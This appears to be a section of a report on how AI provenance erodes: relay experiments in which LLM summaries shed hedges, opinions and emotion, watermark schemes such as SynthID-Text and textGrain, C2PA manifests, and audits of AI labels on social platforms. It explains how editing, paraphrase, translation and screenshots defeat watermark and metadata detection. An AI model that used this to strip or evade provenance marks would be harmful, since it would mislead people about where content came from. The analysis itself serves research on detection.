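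If everyone in a chain does this, the second and twentieth listeners are told that the story's source is about equally close. An AI source could disappear the same way. Someone who hears "my colleague got this from a chatbot" may tell the next person only "my colleague says". People have a reason to keep mentioning a source that impresses their listeners, so whether they mention the chatbot may depend largely on whether chatbots impress people. Altay and colleagues did not test whether they do.

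When people pass on a claim, information about its reliability is lost more easily than the claim itself. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. Other participants heard either the original recording or the passed-on version, then stated their beliefs, with money at stake. Much more of the information about the forecast's reliability was lost than of the forecast itself. In another version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that the loss was more than twice as large. The pattern held under several ways of rewarding the people who passed on the forecasts.

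An AI label is this kind of information because it indicates how carefully readers should treat a claim but isn't part of the claim. People would probably drop the label early when retelling the claim aloud, though not when forwarding it in an email.

### A news story through 100 AI relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara replaced the people with a language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries, and marked 26 details in it. They prompted the model to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the original story, received the result and the same instruction, and so on for 100 relays. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

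On average, 8.8 of the 26 details were left at the end. Most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, after which the number left stayed around nine. The text shrank to about 50 words. When the researchers then asked the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader, it restored almost nothing, which is unsurprising because it had never seen the original.

| Type of detail | Example from the story | Share left after 100 relays |
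|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% |
| Organization | City Council | 50% |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% |
| Hedges | "likely to increase" | Under 25% |
| Quotations | "a turning point" | Under 25% |
| Opinions | The timeline is unrealistic | Under 25% |

The number of hedges and opinions fell by half after a single relay. This early loss matters more for office chains than the final count, because few office texts are rewritten dozens of times.

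Removing a hedge creates false certainty only when the hedged claim stays in the text. In the story, a councilman argued that the budget was likely to increase. Readers could mistake the increase for a fact if the model kept the prediction but dropped "likely", but not if it deleted the whole argument. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the hedged statements often remained, but the opinions they tracked disappeared as quickly as the hedges, so the model must often have deleted an opinion along with its hedge. That creates a different problem, because a reader of the short version may not learn that anyone objected.

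### How the relays changed tone, viewpoints and emotion

The same chains made some texts more cautious. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight, with wording that ranged from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact". The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. The initially strong versions finished at 4.54 on average and the hedged ones at 4.29, so a reader could hardly tell from the final tone whether the original writer had been guessing or certain.

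When Belem and colleagues had models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, certainty mostly rose. This may be because the models pull everything toward a moderate tone, which would make cautious writing, such as most medical reports, sound surer.

The texts also became less likely to attribute views to people as they were relayed. A balanced text about data privacy began with three perspectives held by different people. After 100 relays, a keyword count found fewer than one of the three on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had dropped from 100% to 59%. The model increasingly replaced phrases like "some observers suggest" with frameworks and principles, sometimes in numbered lists. It rarely took a side, but it presented a disagreement between people as if it were a neutral analysis.

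In texts that contained competing arguments about housing or a controversial campus speaker, the arguments that the researchers had classed as strong kept 25% of their tracked phrases, compared with 14% for the weak ones. The model did not consistently favor either political side. Some weak arguments kept much more of their wording when they appeared alone. For example, an argument about a university's reputation kept 38% of its phrases when it was the only argument in the text, but only 15% when it appeared with three others. An AI summary would probably drop a minor legal objection from a memo full of stronger points.

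Emotional posts about changing jobs became calmer, and the most intense ones changed most. After 100 relays, the AI judge still read 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, but only 4% of the disgusted posts as disgusted. The researchers then told the model to write for a human reader instead of another agent, and in that one step the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%. Most of the rest read as hopeful. If a worried engineer's message reaches a director through an AI summary, the worry might survive several technical relays and disappear in the version written for the director.

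### What human readers made of the result

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original or the version that had gone through all 100 relays and the final rewrite. Readers of the original library story answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. This mainly measures what the text still contained. Only 1% of those who read the relayed version could identify the councilman who had voted against the project, because he had usually dropped out of the story. Readers noticed that something was missing and rated the relayed text less informative.

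The higher credibility ratings were for paragraphs about sweeteners, not the library story, so they are not evidence that people trusted the story more while learning less from it. Readers rated the relayed sweetener paragraphs as more credible than the originals, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for a hedged version and 0.90 for an assertive one. The researchers had written the originals to be awkwardly timid or absurdly confident, so almost any competent edit might have made them more believable.

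The same readers said they would be more willing to share the relayed paragraphs. For the hedged text, average willingness rose from 3.19 to 4.20 out of seven. If people acted on this, smoothing a text would raise its branching number as well as remove its warnings. However, what people say they would share is weak evidence of what they do share. The experiment also did not test readers on texts from the middle of the chain, so it doesn't show whether one or two relays would have had a similar effect.

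### Translation chains

An earlier experiment produced a worse kind of damage. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car. By the tenth round of translation into Thai and back, it described a bus being fined. By the hundredth, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

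Gemini mostly deleted details, and a 50-word story looks incomplete, but these translators replaced details with new ones, so the text still looked whole. The damage depended heavily on the language. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles, facts disappeared roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French, although both estimates are imprecise. Text also deteriorated when Mohamed and colleagues tested chains of rephrasing. They reduced the distortion with stricter prompts and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

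The models tested were small even for 2025, and current ones surely translate better. But a multinational company that relies on a cheap translation model could still introduce this sort of error, and a reader who knows only one of the languages could not check the translation.

### How much of the loss comes from the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) objects that in simulations where AI agents stand in for people, a model that drops details may just be following its prompt. The paper reviewed 576 such simulations and reran five, including a telephone game in which 15 agents passed on a message. The original prompt told the agents to do this "as accurately as possible". The rerun used OpenAI's old gpt-3.5-turbo model and tested the prompt with those words, without them, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

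The meaning drifted faster when the request for accuracy was removed. The team also found no statistically significant difference between the agents with no such instruction and those trying to be inaccurate, and concluded that the apparent faithfulness had come from the prompt. The first result is solid. The second is less convincing because the estimated difference was about four times as large as in the first comparison (0.044 against 0.011) but much less precise, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

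The objection in *The PIMMUR Principles* still applies to the library story, in the opposite direction, though the paper does not test that story and its rules are not meant for research on how AI systems behave among themselves. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts", which encourages the model to leave things out. A human assistant given the same instruction would also cut a passing mention of a 2019 parks project. Ghafouri and Ferrara's emotion results show how much a prompt can do, since changing the audience in the final instruction altered the anxious posts more than 100 relays had.

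The best evidence on this point comes from *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), in which each model in a chain had to reissue a complete work brief. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task, how many items it involved and what was forbidden. After six relays, a strong commercial model had preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, from ordinary prose to structured data. When also instructed to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact, it lost none. Making the model analyze the brief before passing it on changed the results by less than two percentage points.

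A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of the facts under the same instructions. So a good prompt was not enough without a capable model. The comparison with the library story is rough, because the two experiments used different models, texts and chain lengths. But the library story lost half its hedges and opinions in one relay, so its longer chain cannot fully explain the difference.

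The twelve facts Zeng tracked were names, numbers, deadlines and rules. None was a hedge or a quotation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that keeps every number would also keep hedges such as "may". Belem and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since the models they tested often changed a sentence's certainty even when told to preserve it.

Faithful relaying also preserves errors. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. The error did not noticeably damage the other facts, but no model could have corrected it from the message alone. Similarly, a perfectly faithful chain would still have passed the West Midlands force's invented football match on to the council panel.

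### From laboratory chains to office chains

Every participant in these experiments produces a new version, whereas office workers often forward an email verbatim. Most of the forwarded threads in company records ended after one round. How much the wording changes depends on the number of rewrites, which may be much smaller than the number of people. An answer could pass through five inboxes and change only once, when someone asks a chatbot to shorten it or, as happened with the Chinese ship, to put it into a standard format.

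The first rewrite is a better guide to a chain like that than the state of a text after 100 relays, and it is often where the loss is steepest. The library story lost half its hedges in the first rewrite, and the triclosan conversations lost information fastest in the first two handovers. Zeng's strong model lost little, and most of that loss came when it first put the brief into a new format. An organization that wanted to protect its caveats would therefore do better to check the first AI summary of a document than to worry about long chains. The exception is weak models, which kept losing facts at later relays.

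Unlike the participants in these experiments, office workers can also go back to the source. A manager who doubts a summary can open the attachment or call whoever wrote it. That should reduce the damage, but only if something in the summary makes the manager doubt it, and a smooth text with no hedges gives little reason for doubt.

Chains that mix people and AI are closer to office life, but few studies use them. *Lost Before Translation* lists them as future work. Li and colleagues built some for creative writing, with 333 people and 427 stories. Each story went through planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, one person took one of these roles and AI did the rest. When that person did the planning, the stories became more varied and stayed so through all the later AI stages.

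Li and colleagues also found that people removed or transformed more of a story than AI did. The AI agents tended to keep the existing text and elaborate on it, whereas Gemini had cut the library story by about three quarters. This is probably because the agents were asked to be creative, while Gemini was asked for the important parts. An office worker who asks a chatbot to "improve" a draft may get unchecked additions, and one who asks for a summary may lose the caveats.

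None of these experiments tests whether an AI label stays with a text as it is passed on. The mixed chains measured creativity, variety and enjoyment, and the human chains that tracked sources and reliability included no AI. Researchers could give people a labeled chatbot answer and ask them to send it to a colleague however they normally would, whether by forwarding it, copying part of it, retelling it or having another chatbot shorten it. They would ask each recipient along the chain who or what wrote the text. Participants would have to choose the method themselves, because a label that disappears in every retelling could still reach most readers if people usually forward the text.

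## Tests of watermarks and signed metadata under ordinary handling

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so unlike a visible AI label, it stays with a copied paragraph until someone changes the wording. Signed metadata is attached to the file, so people lose it when they copy the text or picture out. Ordinary office habits such as quoting, editing, translating and taking screenshots put both kinds of mark at risk.

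### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) set out a way to hide a signal in those draws:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding text to seed a random-number generator.
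2. The generator splits the vocabulary into favored tokens (the "green list") and the rest.
3. The model raises the scores of the favored tokens a little and draws as usual. It can still pick another token when that one clearly fits better.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the split at each position and counts how many tokens in the text are favored.

A person writing without the key will hit favored words only by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from chance with a score that *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calls standard:

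$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of favored tokens in the text, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that the generator favors at each step. By chance, the text would be expected to contain $\gamma T$ favored tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, or how much it typically varies.

Suppose each word is one token, half the vocabulary is favored ($\gamma = 0.5$), and a 200-word answer contains 130 favored words. The table shows how the answer's score changes when someone quotes 50 of its words, with the same proportion favored, or pastes the whole answer into a longer, otherwise unmarked document.

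| Text checked | Words | Favored | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 |
| A 50-word quotation | 50 | 32.5 | 25 | 2.12 |
| The answer inside an 800-word document | 800 | 430 | 400 | 2.12 |

With a threshold of 4, as in the 2023 paper's example, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should trigger a false alarm. Only the whole answer exceeds that threshold, even though the long document still contains every marked word. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the other two texts, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 44.

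A detector can do better with the long document by searching it for the stretch with the most favored words. Each extra stretch it checks is another chance to find many favored words by coincidence, so the threshold has to rise. *ByteMark* (2026) suggests this search for text that people are likely to have edited, and *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) tests methods for locating the marked passages in a document with several sources.

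Searching doesn't help with a very short quotation. Even if every word is favored, the score is only $\sqrt{T}$, so a text needs at least 16 words to reach 4. The sentence about the bus driver's dizzy spells had about a dozen. The manager's six-word verdict contained none of the chatbot's sentence, so the rota planner could not have used any watermark to find out where it came from.

### SynthID-Text and its rivals

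Google's SynthID-Text replaces the favored list with a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its normal probabilities. Software then scores each candidate using the key and the preceding words, pairs the candidates, and keeps the higher scorer from each pair. It repeats this among the winners, with new scores each round, until one word is left.

For example, suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and draws "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "damp". In the first round, "overcast" and "damp" score 1 and "grey" scores 0, so "overcast" and "damp" advance. In the second round, "damp" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so the model writes "damp". The scores change with the preceding words, so no word is always favored. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the words in the text score higher than chance would explain.

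If only one word makes sense, all the candidates are the same and the tournament doesn't affect which word is chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Newton's book, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Names, figures and quotations therefore carry little of the watermark, although they are often the parts of an answer that a recipient most needs to check.

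Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. It first marked models released after 2 August 2026, when the European Union's rules on marking AI content took effect, and has since added older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 marked models. For six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

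OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the green list and an older method called Gumbel-max, in which the key supplies the random numbers used to draw each word, without the model having to favor particular words. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark text for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU within weeks. API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own products, can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world. Text that ChatGPT writes for an office in Britain or the United States is unmarked by default.

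The French company Mistral published another design, Keyrings, on 2 December. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that Keyrings beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text when the schemes reduced the variety of a model's answers by the same amount. Each company designed its own comparison, so neither of these conflicting rankings is strong evidence of which design is best.

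### Detection after copying, editing and translation

The table below combines the figures that Rijo reports from OpenAI, Mistral's results, and two sets of results from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026). One set comes from that paper's own paraphrasing test, and the other comes from a 2025 study of paraphrasing and translation that it cites. The tests used different texts and thresholds, so the table does not rank the schemes.

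| Handling | Scheme | Marked texts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 200 tokens | textGrain | About 80% | 1% (target) |
| None, 400 tokens | textGrain | About 95% | 1% (target) |
| None, 256 tokens | Keyrings | 91–95% | 0.1% (target) |
| A quarter of the words changed | textGrain | 17% | 1% (target) |
| Paraphrase, 2025 study | SynthID-Text | 49.8% | |
| Translation, 2025 study | SynthID-Text | 23.2% | |
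| Paraphrase, 2026 test | SynthID-Text | 1 of 59 texts detected beforehand | 5.4% (measured) |

Pasting a whole answer into an email doesn't change its words, so the figures for unedited text should apply however many people forward it. Even without edits, the textGrain detector misses about one in five psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words.

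Watermarks are harder to detect in quotations because quotations are shorter. If textGrain's score grows with the square root of length, as $z$ does, an 80% detection rate at 200 tokens implies about 23% at 50 tokens. The same calculation predicts 98% at 400 tokens, slightly above the 95% OpenAI measured, so the estimate for short quotations may be slightly off too.

Changing one word in a watermarked text also spoils the scores of the words just after it, because the detector uses earlier words to work out how to score each later one. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) uses the standard SynthID-Text setup on an open model, in which each score depends on the four preceding tokens. A changed word therefore spoils its own score and the next four. This means that scattered edits do more damage than the same number of edits in one block, so a colleague who polishes every sentence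 weakens the watermark more than one who replaces a paragraph. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the positions keep their original scores, and the 200-word answer in the example above would drop from 4.24 to about 1.0. If the editor instead rewrote one block of 50 words, only those words and the four after them would lose their scores, and the total would fall to about 3.1.

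*ByteMark* appears to show much sturdier watermarks. SynthID-Text still had an AUC of at least 0.998 after 15% of the words were randomly deleted or 15% more tokens were inserted. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked texts. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 and 1% false positives finds only half the marked texts. With SynthID-Text's AUC of 0.998, it would find about 96%. But the models in this test were continuing web pages, which probably gives them more choice of words than answering a factual question does.

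Translation and AI rewriting usually replace more words than a light edit. In *MarkTune* (2025), translating text marked with SynthID-Text into another language and back changed 39% of the tokens, and two settings of a paraphrasing program changed 46% and 76%. Researchers are developing watermarks tied to meaning instead of exact wording. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) found its own design the strongest of those it compared after translation into German and French.

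The two results for paraphrased SynthID-Text are far apart, at about half and almost none. This may be partly because the marks in the 2026 test were hard to detect even before paraphrasing. Its detectors found only 30% and 17% of the unaltered texts marked with two green-list schemes. Marks that barely pass the detection threshold will not survive much rewriting, so the 2026 result probably understates how well a strong mark on a long text would survive.

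A rewrite can also add a new mark. If someone asks Claude to translate or shorten a ChatGPT answer, Claude chooses the new words, so the result may carry Claude's watermark instead of OpenAI's. A recipient who checks only for OpenAI's mark would then find nothing. Anthropic's key can't detect other companies' watermarks, so the recipient would have to try each company's detector. If the AI that reformatted the Chinese ship report had marked its output, the reformatting would have left a mark that software could detect, even as it hid the report's origin from human readers.

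People who want to remove a watermark can do more than an ordinary editor, so a missing mark is no evidence that they did not use AI.

### When false alarms exceed the stated rate

The formula for $z$ treats every word as an independent test, but real documents repeat phrases. If a contract uses the same phrase ten times, the detector may count one coincidence ten times. Suppose a 200-word form contains 50 different word combinations, each appearing four times. The standard deviation of the favored count is then twice what the formula assumes, and a threshold of 4 flags about one unmarked form in 44 instead of one in 31,600.

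*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the $z$ test is imprecise and gives more false positives than expected. A common remedy is to count each combination only once. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) examines whether the guarantees of seven text schemes and three image schemes hold. For the green list, it counts each combination once and replaces $z$ with an exact probability. This correction still assumes that the lists for different contexts are independent.

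Watermark detectors can also flag paraphrased human writing. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* found that the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, although none contained a watermark. Because the sample is small, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 3% and almost 10%.

The effect of a false-positive rate depends on how many of the checked texts are marked. Imagine a company checks 10,000 passages, 1,000 of them from a marked model. With 80% detection and 1% false positives, it correctly flags 800 passages and wrongly flags 90. If staff have changed a quarter of the words in the AI passages and detection falls to 17%, it correctly flags only 170 and still wrongly flags 90. About a third of the people the company then questions about using AI would have been wrongly flagged, and it would have missed 830 AI passages.

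### What a C2PA manifest contains

Signed metadata avoids most of this guesswork, because software can verify a digital signature with near certainty if the record is still there. The C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition behind it, calls the record a manifest. It has three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as which program made it, whether a generative model produced it and what edits followed. One assertion contains a hash of the content, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if the content does.
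- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- **The signature** covers the claim. The signer creates it with a private key, and a certificate identifies the signer.

To check a file, a program verifies the signature, compares each assertion with the claim, and recalculates the hash of the content. If someone changes "made by AI" to "taken with a camera", the assertion no longer matches the claim. If someone moves the manifest from one picture to another, the content hash no longer matches. The calculation skips the part of the file that stores the manifest, because a manifest could not contain a hash of itself.

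Suppose a designer crops an AI image in a program that supports C2PA. The program adds and signs a new manifest that records the crop, refers to the old manifest as an "ingredient" and includes a hash of the cropped picture. A later reader can see that an AI system made the image and that someone cropped it. A program without C2PA support leaves a gap in this history. It may discard the manifest when it saves the file, or keep the old manifest with the new pixels. In the second case the check fails, so an innocent resize can look much like tampering.

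Copying text loses the manifest, the record attached to the file, because the clipboard takes only the characters and perhaps their formatting. A screenshot loses it too, because the phone or computer makes a new image from what is on the screen without reading the original file. Anthropic says that screenshots, format conversion and re-saving can all strip its metadata. Some platforms also remove metadata when people upload a picture.

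Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to files in supported formats such as PNG, JPEG and SVG. Many chatbot answers are typed text rather than files, so they have only a watermark. The bus company's chain, for example, had no file that could have carried signed metadata.

### Finding the record after a screenshot

A watermark can help recover a signed manifest that a file has lost. The software that makes the image hides a short identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in an online database. If someone later sends a screenshot, a detector reads the identifier and retrieves the record. The original hash will not match the screenshot, so the reader has to compare the two pictures to confirm that the record belongs to the screenshot. Someone must also keep the database running for as long as people share the image.

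OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to its images in 2024 and, according to Rijo, added SynthID watermarks alongside it in May 2026. A SynthID watermark that doesn't lead to a stored manifest can't restore an image's edit history, but it can still identify the image as AI-made after the metadata is gone.

Google built SynthID's image mark to survive handling that destroys metadata. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, lists cropping, compression, filtering and screenshots among the changes it is meant to survive, and The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* adds resizing. Compression breaks a manifest's hash even when the picture looks the same, because the hash depends on the exact data. A watermark spread faintly across the whole picture can lose some detail and still leave enough signal for a detector to find. But surviving these changes is a design goal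 rather than a measured detection rate, so it does not show whether images keep their marks more reliably than text.

### Who can check, and what a hit means

Anyone can now check images, video and audio for SynthID. On 7 October 2026, Google gave the public access to its detector, which can check content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Anthropic also has a free tool that reads its Content Credentials.

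Text is different because an ordinary office worker who receives a suspicious paragraph has no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's detector. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organizations case by case. It says it keeps the detector off the public web partly because the tool could miss marks or raise false alarms. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, educational organizations and independent researchers, and for some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with EU law.

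Outsiders struggle to establish even that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov tested Claude without Anthropic's key by repeatedly asking it to copy a number and then name one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice of fruit depend on the number. A published version of this test found no such dependence in any of its first ten setups, although Anthropic says the model, Claude Fable 5.1, is watermarked. A redesigned test found the dependence in Fable but not in two older Claude models that were not yet watermarked. The result was inconclusive under his own rules because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. When Anthropic later watermarked the two older models, one began to show a shift in fruit choice of the same size. That suggests a watermark, but an unwatermarked open model had produced an equally large shift.

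A positive result shows only that a particular company's system probably produced or processed some of the text. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, points out that it does not show whether the text is accurate, who owns it or how much a person edited it. A model's true and false answers carry the same mark, so if Copilot had watermarked its answer about the West Ham match, a detector would have given the same result as for a correct fixture list from Copilot.

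Detecting a watermark can also make human work look machine-made. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that this may happen when Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. The risk is small for proofreading, since a few corrected words may be too little to detect, according to Anthropic. It is greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word of the new version even though the facts and arguments are still the author's.

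A mark also doesn't show whether a text is confidential or who may read it, so a detector would have treated the driver's medical summary the same way as a recipe. Neither Anthropic's text watermark nor its Content Credentials identify the user, so unlike a recipient-specific mark, they can't show who leaked a document.

Checking a sensitive file can disclose it, because the person checking has to send it to whoever runs the detector. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes uploaded media once it returns a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. Google also bars bulk queries, so a company could not use the public site to screen every picture its staff receive.

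## Audits of AI labels on social media and the rules behind them

When someone posts an AI-made picture on social media, the platform can check the file for a mark and show every viewer a label. It can also ignore the mark or delete it while processing the file. Audits have found large platforms doing all three.

For the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords at the end of August 2026 and collected 10,722 public posts containing images or video. Fifteen keywords, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", covered subjects on which a convincing fake could affect public safety or debate. The other five, such as "madewithai", were about AI itself.

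### Deepfakes in search results

Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. At least two of them judged each post, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found that 177 were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and classed 75 of those as deepfakes. Following EU guidance, they defined a deepfake as content that resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

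The 400 posts under the 15 risk keywords included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an AI label. The 29 unlabelled deepfakes made up about 7% of those posts. With so few deepfakes, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%.

The paper's abstract describes these labels as "platform-applied", but some may have come from the people who posted the content. All four platforms let creators add labels, and on X and YouTube the researchers could not reliably tell who had added one. The abstract also gives the deepfakes' median views as 160,000, based on 59 deepfakes with view counts. These were found under both kinds of keyword, and some had labels. The average was 8 million views, so a few must have had very large audiences. The researchers found the posts through the platforms' recommendations, which probably favor popular content, so a typical deepfake may reach far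 fewer people.

The annotators counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts that they couldn't identify as AI had a platform's AI label, which suggests that the annotators missed some of the most convincing fakes. Counting those fakes could raise or lower the 33%, because nobody knows how often platforms label them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also counted labels in the full collection and uploaded AI-made files of their own.

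| Platform | Risk-keyword posts with a label | AI-keyword posts with a label | Labels visible without a click | Labels added by creators | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% | 10 of 17 |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown | 5 of 8 |

The first two columns are not success rates, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were made with AI. Instagram may be better than X at finding AI content or have more of it. The annotated sample gives a fairer comparison. In that sample, the platforms had labelled between 20% and 50% of the AI-made posts found under risk keywords, but it is too small to rank the platforms.

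Two in five of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description, where someone scrolling past would not see them.

### Uploads from ten AI tools

On 21 September the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files, because some tools could make only one of the two. They posted each file to every platform that accepted it and looked for a label 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

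Two of the files, both from a tool called Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Excluding Luma's seven uploads leaves 52 that did contain a readable mark, and the platforms labelled 34 of these, or 65%.

The companies say little about how they detect AI content, and X doesn't name any method. Instagram lists "industry-standard" marks and signals from the AI tools of its owner, Meta. TikTok lists its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, the signed record attached to a file. YouTube lists its own tools, C2PA and an internal detection system that it introduced in May 2026.

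The results only partly fit these descriptions. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok missed a Runway file, an Adobe file and both OpenAI files, although all four had valid C2PA records. YouTube missed OpenAI and Grok videos that also had valid records, but labelled the Luma video, which its internal system may have recognized from the picture.

YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal system added, but not one based on stronger evidence such as C2PA metadata. This protects creators from false alarms, but it also lets dishonest creators remove a correct label if they first strip the metadata.

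Platforms also rely on creators to declare AI content, but their rules differ. X does not require disclosure. Instagram requires it for realistic video and audio but not for still images, so someone can post a realistic fake photograph there without breaking the rule.

### Marks lost between platforms

Before deleting the test posts, the researchers downloaded copies wherever they could and checked them again for the original marks. Most were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find, which makes sense if those marks are watermarks in the pixels. But only four of the 17 original files had a watermark that those tools could detect.

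This loss matters most when content moves from one platform to another. For example, Instagram and TikTok both labelled a Grok video that had C2PA metadata but no detectable watermark. If someone downloads the video from Instagram and posts it on TikTok, the downloaded file probably has no mark for TikTok to read. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not report testing this, so nobody knows how often the second platform would still add a label.

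Sharing a link to the Instagram post keeps the label, because the next viewer opens the same page, but the label is lost when someone saves the video and sends it by email or WhatsApp.

As a partial solution, TikTok adds its own mark to the file when it labels a post, both in ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record, so software can still read the mark in a downloaded copy. YouTube did this for some of the test videos. Since TikTok already does it, cost or difficulty seems a weak excuse for other platforms not to.

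### Why earlier audits do not show a trend

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group AI Forensics, examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The news site Indicator instead tested whether platforms labelled AI content that it uploaded itself. In its first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 and used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

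| Audit | Material | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts found by hashtag | 23% | About 50% | Not covered |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Uploads from three companies' tools | 14% | About 33% | About 50% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads from ten tools | 82% | 59% | 63% |

The audits measured different things, which may explain why the table shows TikTok getting worse before it got better and Instagram improving almost sixfold in six months. The June 2025 figures describe other people's posts, and some of those people may have removed the marks while others may have disclosed the AI themselves. Unlike Rijsbosch and colleagues, Stanusch and colleagues accepted a hashtag or caption as a label on TikTok. Their Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts, so one more labelled post would have raised it by about eight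 percentage points.

The choice of AI tools matters just as much in upload tests. In September, X labelled all seven files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, and none of the ten files from the other tools. An auditor could therefore have scored X at 100% or 0% on the same day, depending on the tools chosen. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the result. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only one of the eight told users the video was fake. This shows a gap in labelling, but one video is not enough to estimate how often the apps label AI content.

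Indicator's two audits are easier to compare with each other because they covered the same five platforms. Between October and March, every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share. Pinterest's share, for example, rose from 55% to 67%.

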